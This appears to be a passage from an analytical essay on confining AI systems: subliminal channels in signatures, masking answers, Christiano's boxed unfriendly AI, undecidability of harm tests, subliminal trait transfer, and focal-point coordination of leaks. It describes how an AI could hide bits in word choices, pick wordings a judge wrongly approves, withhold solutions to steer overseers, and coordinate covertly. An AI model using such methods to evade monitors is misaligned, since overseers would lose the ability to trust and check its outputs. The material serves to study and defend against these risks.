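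The exercise soon becomes impossible for a series of questions, because there are too many possible sequences of answers to plan for. Ten linked questions have 59,049, and a hundred have about 5 × 10^47. The task stays manageable if people check each answer independently before asking the next question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke required when splitting a question between two oracles. The limit then protects people even if they know nothing about the oracle's motives, but only for questions whose answers they can check some other way.

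## Digital signatures and written reports: why open-ended answers escape masking

Checking an answer can show that it is correct, but not that it is the only correct one. If several answers pass the check, a program can signal by choosing among them. Cryptographers ran into this problem in the 1980s with digital signatures, which are numbers attached to a message to prove who sent it.

### The prisoners' problem

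In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, imagined two accomplices in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read them. He might forge messages, so the prisoners insist on proof that each one is genuine. Simmons showed that they can hide an escape plan in the proof, with nothing suspicious in the message itself.

The problem came from arms control, as Simmons explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country would receive messages from equipment on another's territory. The receiving country would want to know that the host country hadn't altered the messages, and the host would want to know that they contained only the agreed data, so it would get a key to decrypt them.

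In Simmons's simplest example, the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the whole thing. A forger who doesn't have the encryption key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing something that decrypts to a message ending in 16 zeros. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and both encrypted versions of a message decrypt to the same text. The host reads the text it expected and accepts the message, while the receiver gains one bit by noting which version arrived. This weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted messages now pass and a forger's chance rises to 1 in 32,768.

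Some signature schemes can hide much more. In one by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, everyone knows a prime number p, a number g and the signer's public key k = g^u (mod p), where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Only the signer knows u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates

x = g^r (mod p)

and finds a y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by testing whether k^x × x^y = g^m (mod p).

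Suppose p = 23, g = 5 and u = 3, so k = 10, and the message is 7. The signature is (20, 7) if the signer picks r = 5, and (10, 7) if the signer picks r = 3. Both pass the warden's test, but an accomplice who knows u can recover r from the signature, so r can be the hidden message. The signer can choose from ten permitted values of r, which gives log2 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Simmons calculated that, with numbers of realistic size, the signature can hide about as much information as the open message contains. But the accomplice must know the signer's secret number and could use it to forge signatures.

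### One valid signature

The channel closes if a scheme allows only one valid signature for each message and public key. The warden can't produce that signature himself, but if it verifies, he knows the signer could not have chosen a different one for that message.

If only one answer can pass, the warden gets the same protection as Lampson's masking, so masking doesn't require the caller to know the answer.

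*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) shows that when an attacker secretly alters signing software, a broad class of schemes is unsafe even if each signature involves only one random bit. Leaking one bit per signature, the software can give away a 256-bit key in 256 signatures. Unique signatures, which allow only one valid signature per message, resist these attacks as long as the altered software produces only valid signatures.

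The warden has to check every signature before passing it on, not just a sample. Altered software could work perfectly until somebody asked it to sign one particular message, and then print the secret key instead of a signature. Testers would be very unlikely to try that message.

Ateniese and colleagues also point out that a scheme can be deterministic without having unique signatures. Suppose the rules require the signer to calculate r from the message instead of picking it at random. An honest signer will then always give the same signature for the same message, but a dishonest signer can use a different r and still produce a signature that passes verification. Similarly, an AI that always gives the same answer to the same question may still have settled on the answer that suits it best.

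### Three kinds of answer

Lampson masked the bill but not the tax figure, which went only to the customer. But an AI's answer may reach other people, other AI systems or a later copy of the same AI, and the person who asked for it may be the one the AI is trying to influence. Its supervisors therefore have reason to mask the answer too. Whether they can depends on the question.

Sometimes the caller could work out the answer without the AI. If a shopkeeper asks an AI to add up a column of sales, a supervisor can find the total with a pocket calculator and block any other figure. Masking works perfectly in this case, but the shopkeeper has little need for the AI.

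Yampolskiy defined a "safe question" as one that a person could answer without the AI. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cancer treatments, each of which would take three years to test, and asks which to try first. The scientist could find out by testing both, so the AI can save up to three years but can't change what people eventually discover. However, the scientist can't check the answer before acting on it, so restricting the AI to safe questions limits the damage from a bad answer but isn't masking.

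Other questions have a single answer that is hard to find but easy to check. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors in ascending order. An AI asked to factorise 8,051 must reply "83, 97". A trusted program can confirm that both numbers are prime and that they multiply to 8,051. Factorising a number with hundreds of digits can be extremely hard, but checking the factors is still quick, so the AI does useful work without having any choice of answer.

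The caller still has to settle small details. Without the rule about ascending order, the AI could send one bit by choosing between "83, 97" and "97, 83". Extra spaces, leading zeros and the timing of the reply can also carry signals, so the trusted program should print the numbers itself, at a fixed time. The AI can still signal by refusing to answer.

Many things people want from a capable AI have more than one acceptable version. Two valid proofs of a theorem can use different methods, two different programs can do the same job, and two good reports on a bridge can differ in almost every sentence. A checker that accepts all good answers leaves the AI free to choose among them.

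Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even an ordinary bill can fall into this group. If the billing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program that the customer can't run or inspect, the customer may be able to judge only whether the bill looks roughly right, and masking is lost. Similarly, someone reading an AI's report can often tell that a paragraph looks reasonable but not that it had to be written that way.

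### Counting the free choice

The arithmetic is the same as for the bills: N equally acceptable answers leave the AI log2 N bits of free choice.

| Answer | Acceptable versions | Free choice in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prime factors in ascending order | 1 | 0 |
| Ten different prime factors in any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Puzzle with 2^20 solutions | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Report with 300 independent two-way word choices | 2^300 | 300 |

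In a two-way word choice, such as "begin" or "start", either word would do. A report of a few pages could easily contain 300 of these choices, enough to send ten taxpayer numbers. Readers would find no false statements or odd sentences in the report.

The figure of 300 bits assumes that both words are equally natural. If most writers use the more common word nine times in ten, an AI must do the same to seem ordinary. Each choice then carries about 0.47 bits, and the whole report carries about 141 bits. In principle, a capable AI can hide a message this way without leaving any statistical trace.

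An author also chooses which facts to include. If the AI has found 40 relevant facts about the bridge and has room for 12, it can choose them in about 5.6 billion ways. This adds only 32 bits, but it may affect the reader much more than the choice between "begin" and "start". A report that mentions every crack gives a different impression from one that mentions every repair, even if both are accurate.

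### Demanding the first solution

One way to remove the choice is to put all possible answers in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and accept only the first that works. For a puzzle with 2^20 solutions, this reduces the free choice from 20 bits to zero.

It is hard to check that a solution is the first. Suppose the puzzle consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A computer can test one set of decisions almost instantly, but to confirm that it comes first, it may have to rule out every earlier set. If the solutions are scattered at random, the first will be about 2^80 places down the list. At a billion tests a second, a computer would take 38 million years to reach it.

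The AI may be able to prove that its solution comes first in order. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies conversations in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces an ordinary computer that a solution is the one a fixed rule picks out. For some problems, this takes only a few exchanges. For instance, if two networks have the same shape, the prover can show that its way of matching their points is the first in order.

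Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such a short conversation is unlikely to exist for the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, a class that includes many scheduling problems. This holds for any rule that picks out one solution. If such a conversation did exist, a widely held belief about the difficulty of computing would be false. A longer conversation can prove which solution comes first, but the number of exchanges grows with the size of the puzzle, and the prover may need enormous computing power. For some easier problems, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods for verifying the chosen solution much faster than the caller could find it alone.

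A less demanding idea is to question the AI in small steps. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) describes a hostile AI that produces solutions inside the box, where a trusted filter checks them. The filter tells people only whether it received a valid solution, and always after exactly ten minutes. For the puzzle with 100 decisions, people could first ask for a solution that begins with "yes". If the filter reports success, they next ask for one that begins "yes, yes". If not, they ask for one that begins "no, yes". After about 100 questions, each put to a fresh AI, they have the whole solution.

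Christiano also described a shortcut in which people add random conditions to the puzzle, each ruling out about half of the remaining solutions. After 20 conditions, a puzzle with 2^20 solutions has about one left, and the AI can safely send that solution in full because no other would pass.

Both versions depend on the AI's honesty when it says it has found nothing. It can't fake a success, because the filter requires a solution, but it can hold one back. A series of AIs could withhold solutions at the right moments to steer people towards one the AIs had agreed on. Christiano meant to prevent this by rewarding every success and destroying every AI that failed. Commenters replied that an AI might accept destruction if this helped a later one escape, and Christiano eventually added that the scheme doesn't work. The scheme was meant to remove the AI's choice of answer, but it relied on the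 AI's aims, which the people outside don't know.

Even when the method works, it may produce a poor answer. The alphabetically first bridge design that meets the building code is unlikely to be the cheapest or the most pleasant to cross. If the caller asks for the cheapest design instead, somebody has to prove that no cheaper one exists.

### Checking proofs by machine

A proof checker is a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. It doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be short and simple enough for people to inspect closely. With a sound checker, an AI can't make people accept a false theorem.

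Checking a proof makes it reliable but not unique. An AI can add unnecessary steps, reorder independent ones or choose among several methods, and the checker will accept every version. Christiano warned that a valid proof could also contain a coded threat.

The caller can avoid this by keeping the proof in the box and releasing only the checker's verdict, which is at most one bit. That is enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a formula is safe to use. But mathematicians usually want to know *why* a theorem is true. As a commenter on Christiano's post noted, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also made great progress on a more general conjecture, which other mathematicians proved a few years later. They could not have built on his work if they had been told only that the theorem was true.

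Machine checking works less well for programs because, as with seL4, a proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down. A program proved to sort every list correctly may still signal through its running time.

### Rewriting the answer

A trusted program can also change the answer after the AI has written it. Ateniese and colleagues do this for signatures with a "reverse firewall", which replaces each valid signature with a random valid signature for the same message. Only some signature schemes allow this, but where it works, no one outside sees which signature the signer chose.

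The firewall has to shut down permanently the first time it receives an invalid signature. Otherwise altered software could send invalid signatures on purpose, and an observer could read a message in the pattern of successes and failures. This rule makes the system fragile, since a single accidental fault also shuts it down.

In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) has the warden take part during signing. The signer chooses a number and gives it to the warden in encrypted form. The warden then supplies a random number, and the signer must use the product of the two. Because the signer committed to a number before seeing the warden's, it can't control the product. The signer can still send one bit by breaking the rules and forcing the warden to stop, but the warden will know. The procedure needs extra messages for every signature, and Desmedt considered it less practical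 than a related method for proving a message genuine without a lasting signature.

Rewriting works well for signatures because every valid signature is equally useful. For the report on the bridge, a simple program could toss a coin for each of the 300 word choices and destroy all 300 hidden bits. This would do little harm to the report if the words were interchangeable. But "crack" and "fracture" may mean different things to an engineer, and a program that doesn't understand the subject can't tell when the difference matters.

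The program would also leave the order of the paragraphs and the selection of facts unchanged. To change those without spoiling the report, it would have to understand bridges nearly as well as the AI did, and people would then need a reason to trust the program.

### Fixing the format

The caller can instead replace the report with a form. Ten questions with four boxes each allow 4^10 possible replies, so the form can carry at most 20 bits, compared with 300 for the report's word choices alone. If the facts determine which box is right and an inspector can check them, the AI has no free choice left.

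A form can collect only the information its designer thought to ask for. If it has fields only for rust, cracks and traffic, the AI can't report that the builders used the wrong bolts, even if that is the real danger. Adding a box for other comments solves this, but it also restores the AI's free choice of what to write. Forms therefore suit routine inspections better than research, where people often hope to learn something they didn't know to ask about.

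These repairs all work by narrowing the set of answers the AI can give. If the caller needs a wider set, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it is safe.

### No general test for harm

A program that could reliably recognise harm would make that decision easier. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no program can recognise harm for every possible program and input.

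The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so the method can't exist.

Now suppose that somebody has a perfect harm test, Harm(R, D), which says whether program R will harm people when given input D. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that does two things:

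1. Run T on I.
2. Then do something that harms people.

Running T is harmless because it happens inside the machine. The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops. The harm test would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no perfect harm test exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure can guarantee its containment.

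The theorem rules out a test that works for *all* programs, but it allows tests that work for some. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), replies to such arguments that people don't have to control a machine that arrived from outer space, because they can design it themselves. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

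Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this will help with superintelligence. Formal proofs have worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but people would want a superintelligent machine to work on epidemics and poverty. Russell's reply also has limited force for today's models, because developers train them rather than assemble them from proven parts.

Masking avoids the problem because nobody has to predict what a program will do. The customer who fills in the bill doesn't need to know whether the tax program will stop. A timer can end it if it runs too long, and the bill stays the same whatever the program calculates. In the proof, the new program can do harm because a harmful action is available to it in the second step. A supervisor who has removed that action doesn't need to know whether the program would have reached it. The theorem therefore doesn't count against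 Lampson's rules, or against a checker that accepts only the ascending list of prime factors.

### Judging one answer at a time

Supervisors can also judge each answer as it comes out, without predicting every answer a model might give. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that passes an answer if a "judge" program approves it and otherwise substitutes a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish in time, every answer that leaves the box has the judge's approval, regardless of how the model works.

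They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. To check prime factors, the judge only has to do arithmetic. To check a report recommending a new drug, it would have to decide whether the evidence is sound, whether the report leaves out a side effect, and what doctors will do after reading it.

If the answer is a program, the judge faces the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved unsolvable in general. The caller can require a simple type of program that always stops, or one that comes with a proof of safety, but this rules out any useful program that doesn't meet the condition.

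In practice, people accept imperfect tests. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that billions of programs run on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety, and that people use their phones every day without disaster. The researchers think approximate methods could bring a harm test's error rate close to zero, but never to zero.

A low error rate is less reassuring when the AI can choose its wording. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful report in a million, depending on small details of the text. By choosing between two words in each of 20 places, the AI can write the same harmful report in more than a million ways, and on average the judge will approve about one of them. If the AI can predict the judge's mistakes, it can submit that version first. If a trusted program randomly changed those 20 words before the judge read the report, the chance of approval would return to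 about one in a million.

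## Number lists that pass on a model's traits: content that inspection cannot clear

A judge that reads an answer can catch only the harm that shows in the text. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, through plain lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nobody hides a message in the lists, and reading them does not reveal the trait.

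### The experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, or system prompt, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." They ask it to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student (train it further) on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without ever showing it the instruction about cats. Afterwards, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions.

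Cloud and colleagues ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to produce the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

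*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that the researchers had AI judges examine the lists and, in other tests, showed the lists to a model without training it on them. Neither method identified the trait. Transfer also failed between different models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. If the lists contained a message that a capable reader could decode, the choice of student model should not matter so much.

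### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The core of the argument, as Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it, runs as follows:

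1. The teacher and the student start with identical parameters.
2. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, which changes its parameters by d.
3. This also changes its outputs on unrelated questions, by about Jd. Here J records how much each output responds to each parameter.
4. The student takes one step towards copying those unrelated outputs. It is still at the common starting point, so the gap it has to close is Jd, and gradient descent moves its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJd.
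5. To compare the directions of the two moves, multiply them together: d · JᵀJd = |Jd|². A square can't be negative.

The student's step therefore points partly the same way as the teacher's and moves the student towards the trait, unless the unrelated outputs didn't change at all. Even then, the step doesn't point away from the teacher's.

A toy network with two parameters, a and b, shows the effect. Its answer to a number question is 3a + b, and its preference for owls is 2a − b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves a to 0.2 and b to −0.1, which raises its owl preference to 0.5 and happens to raise its number answer to 0.5 too. The student is trained only to give the number answer 0.5. Gradient descent moves a three times as far as b, because the answer is three times as sensitive to a, so the student ends with a = 0.15 and b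 = 0.05. This raises its owl preference to 0.25, half the teacher's.

In an unrelated network, the liking for owls might be b − 2a instead. The same lesson would then *lower* it by 0.25.

### From one step to thousands

The theorem covers only a single small step. That step changes the student's parameters and how its outputs respond to further parameter changes, so the next step isn't guaranteed to move the student towards the trait as well. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect.

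*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small network that Cloud and colleagues also used. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts with the parameters the teacher had before training, and learns only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs when both networks are given random noise. Across 100 runs, the students recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

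About 78% of the student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition, but only very slightly. The average alignment was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed only this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. So in this network, the mechanism in the theorem continues over many steps.

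But a shared start doesn't always produce a strong effect. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion. Networks designed for images passed on almost none, because learning the confusion hardly affected their answers about digits.

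### What carries the trait

The theorem doesn't directly cover the main experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. The prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Training on the lists gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

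This also explains why some traits don't transfer. In four cases, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't make the model prefer the animal, and neither did training on the lists.

The evidence for the trait is spread unevenly through a list. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is with and without the teacher's trait. In lists from an owl-loving teacher, the five most revealing tokens account for about 67% of the total difference, on average. But to find those tokens, an inspector needs the teacher and must know which trait to test for.

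The numbers that carry the trait probably have no meaningful connection with owls. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters, then copied the model to make both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened transfer if the signal depended on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives.

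### A fragile effect, or a badly tuned one

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an unstable by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

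Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, found that full fine-tuning also transfers traits if researchers adjust the size of the training steps and supply up to a million lists. This contradicts the claim that transfer requires LoRA, but it also shows that transfer can require a lot of data.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained students that never mentioned owls when the usual system prompt was missing. Measurements of the students' internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every test question. A developer who tested such a student with the wrong prompt would therefore conclude that it had not picked up the trait.

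### More than a favourite animal

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they studied were simple. Three of them later studied harder ones with Jan Dubiński in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). That team trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to as much as 60%.

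Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In a chess test that a model could win only by cheating, a student whose teacher cheated tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

Besides the written numbers, the chess student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each position. The student that learned letter counting needed only the text. Every student did less well than its teacher, but a tendency to cheat is clearly a more serious trait to inherit than a favourite animal.

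### A leak that nobody intends

The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher model picks, and training transfers that change to the student. Unlike the dishonest tax program, the teacher has no message to send. By training the student, the developer unintentionally creates the receiver, and the shared starting parameters take the place of an agreed code.

The transfer is also less exact than a deliberate message would be. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait, such as a liking for another colour, more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of both owl-loving and owl-hating teachers came to represent unrelated images as closer to owls. The effect does not require intent, though a capable model might learn to exploit it.

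The program leaks one of its own dispositions, rather than the customer's data, into the customer's next program. As in the AI-box game, the output goes to the person who asked for it, so delivering it breaks no confinement rule.

The ban on memory doesn't stop this either. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same original model that saw only its predecessor's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first student did so in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. These rates come from chains in which most of the teacher's replies passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so few of its replies passed, and the trait died out.

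### Fixing the numbers or scrambling them

Masking would still work here, even though the teacher isn't sending anything on purpose. If the developer set every number herself, for instance by copying from a table of random digits, the student could learn nothing about the teacher. But then she wouldn't need the teacher. When developers train one model on another's code or explanations, they want the teacher's own choices from among many acceptable answers.

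Limiting capacity is no more practical. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million bits, while specifying one animal out of a thousand takes only about ten. Any limit that kept the dataset useful would leave more than enough capacity for the trait.

Scrambling the output is more promising. In larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers sharply reduced transfer. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this may not work in every model. They drew new lists at random with the same number frequencies as the teacher's, which removed any pattern in the order. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

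### Who the lists can affect

People can read the lists safely, because the effect works by changing a model's parameters in training. The problem arises when somebody uses a box's output to train another model, not when the output goes only to human readers.

Even then, an unrelated model usually acquires little or nothing. Tang and colleagues trained students under many settings and counted those that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. For those students, they measured how much the probability of naming the animal had increased.

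| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters, trained on data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

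Number lists can thus pass on traits between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually weak. Other kinds of training data can carry traits between different models more easily. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. In their own experiments, students that learned from a teacher's probabilities for each next token acquired its preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Those probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left out the probabilities for those names.

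A developer who can't clear a dataset by reading it can still check which model wrote it and avoid training close relatives of that model on it. This rules out some convenient sources. Vo and colleagues point out that developers already refine a model on its own outputs, and train an original model on text from a version of it trained to follow instructions.

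## The one-bit leak: when limiting information does not limit harm

A favourite animal takes only about ten bits to specify, and some harmful facts take even fewer. Whether a patient has a certain disease is a single bit, and leaking it may hurt the patient more than leaking everything else in their file.

Lampson suggested that customers who found a channel too expensive to close could limit its capacity instead. In a note published in June 2026, Schroeder de Witt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that this fallback protects the customer less than it seems to. If the program and its owner can both reason, they can use whatever capacity is left to leak the most damaging fact in the data. The limit on information still holds, but the customer can't conclude that the harm will be small.

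### The argument in steps

Schroeder de Witt starts from the case in which the customer can't run or inspect the billing routine, so masking is lost. With a medical record in place of the tax return, the argument runs like this:

1. The customer can only restrict the form of the bill, so that each one carries, say, one bit.
2. This limits what the owner can learn. Ten bills reveal at most ten bits of her data.
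3. The service and the owner are now agents that can reason, and they share general knowledge about the world. Both know that a diagnosis is worth more to an insurer than a shoe size.
4. The service therefore doesn't need to tell the owner which fact it is sending. Each can work out that the other will settle on the diagnosis.
5. That leaves the bill's whole capacity for the answer. If the answer is yes or no, one bill is enough.

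The fourth step relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out so much that people choose them without having agreed to. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often succeed because they pick 1, 50 or 100.

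This can be described as data compression, with shared knowledge acting as a codebook, and information theory has always allowed the sender and receiver to have one. Schroeder de Witt accepts that description but says it leaves out the danger that the agents choose what to keep according to the damage it will do.

### Measuring a leak by what it is worth

To compare two leaks of the same size, an analyst needs a measure that depends on what the adversary wants. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced one. The analyst writes down a gain function g(w, x), which is what the adversary gains by making guess w when the secret is x. Before any leak, the adversary's best expected gain is

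V(π) = max over w of Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

where π(x) is the probability of each possible secret. After seeing an output y, the adversary updates these probabilities to π_y and chooses again. Averaged over all the outputs of a channel C, the expected gain is

V(π, C) = Σ_y p(y) V(π_y)

The 2012 measure compares the two figures by their ratio. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), also study the difference:

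leakage = V(π, C) − V(π)

Now suppose a medical record has 10,000 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others. The owner cares only about the one bit that gives a diagnosis. The gain is 1 for guessing that bit correctly and 0 otherwise. Before any leak, the owner can do no better than chance, so the expected gain is 0.5. A bill that reveals the diagnosis raises this to 1, so the leakage is 0.5.

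Suppose instead that the programmer picked one of the 10,000 positions at random, told the owner which, and made the bill reveal the bit stored there. The chance that it is the diagnosis is 1 in 10,000, so the expected gain is

(1/10,000) × 1 + (9,999/10,000) × 0.5 = 0.50005

and the leakage is 0.00005. Both bills carry exactly one bit, but by this measure revealing the diagnosis is 10,000 times worse. The table assumes that a correct guess costs the patient $100,000.

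| What the bill reveals | Bits | Owner's chance of guessing the whole record | Owner's chance of guessing the diagnosis | Rise in the patient's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 in 2^10,000 | 50% | $0 |
| A bit picked at random | 1 | 1 in 2^9,999 | 50.005% | $5 |
| The diagnosis | 1 | 1 in 2^9,999 | 100% | $50,000 |

The random bit would be more harmful in a real record, because many entries reveal something about others, as a prescription can reveal a disease. Alvim and colleagues point out that medical research keeps finding new links between diet and disease, so a fact as trivial as someone's favourite dish may become sensitive years after it leaks.

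### Can a small leak guarantee small harm?

The Miracle Theorem, from the 2012 work, seems to contradict Schroeder de Witt. It implies that a one-bit channel can at most double the adversary's expected gain, and a two-bit channel can at most quadruple it, for any secret and any gain function without negative values. So a limit on information does imply a kind of limit on harm. In the example, revealing the diagnosis exactly doubles the owner's expected gain, from 0.5 to 1.

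Such a limit may offer very little protection, because doubling a large expected loss adds a large loss. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system has 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and reveals the password of one user picked at random. This multiplies by 1,024 both the adversary's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords and the chance of getting into at least one account with a single guess. The first chance rises from 1 in 2^10,000 to 1 in 2^9,990, which is still negligible, but the second rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

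The limit also fails if a wrong guess costs the adversary something. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A blackmailer makes $100,000 by threatening a patient who has it, and loses $1,000 by threatening one who doesn't. Threatening a patient picked at random brings in, on average,

0.001 × $100,000 − 0.999 × $1,000 = −$899

so the blackmailer leaves everyone alone and gains nothing. If the bills reveal the diagnosis, the blackmailer can threaten only the patients who have the disease, and makes an average of $100 for every patient in the records. One bit per patient has raised the gain from zero to a positive amount, which no doubling could do.

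The average of $100 also hides the fact that 999 patients lose nothing and one loses $100,000. Measures of "dynamic" leakage avoid this by looking at one output at a time. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes the traditional version, which compares the adversary's expected gain before the run with the gain after one particular output. For a bill that signals the disease, the difference is the full $100,000.

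### Three ways to restore the inference

Schroeder de Witt doesn't conclude that limiting capacity is useless. A designer can still argue from a small leak to small harm after establishing at least one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it doesn't reason about which fact to send.
- The sender and receiver can't coordinate on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact.

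If we trust a sender because it is non-strategic, that condition has to cover whoever wrote or trained it, as well as the sender itself. An ordinary program that leaks by accident has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other fragment of the record. But a dishonest owner of the kind Lampson had in mind could have added a single line that puts an extra cent on the bill if the diagnosis is positive. The program would not be reasoning about anything, yet the leak would be just as bad as if it had chosen what to reveal. Millen also assumed in 1999 that a program exploiting a covert channel would start by locating the sensitive data.

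A reasoning agent still has an advantage over the one-line program, which can report only a field its author knew about. A language model can read ten years of doctors' notes and judge whether they contain anything the patient would pay to hide, a one-bit answer that no program in 1973 could have worked out.

But with a single bit, the owner learns only that there is a secret. If the most damaging fact differs from patient to patient, the service must also identify which fact it is, and picking out one of 10,000 takes another 13.3 bits. The service can leave out those extra bits only if the owner can predict which fact it will pick without seeing the record, and in many such cases a dishonest programmer could have predicted it too.

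### Whether the agents can coordinate

The service and the owner also need a shared code. If the service adds a cent for a healthy patient and the owner takes the extra cent to mean illness, the owner will be wrong every time. This is no obstacle in Lampson's case, because the owner supplied the program and could have settled the code in advance. The requirement is more useful when the sender and receiver come from different developers and have had no chance to agree on a code.

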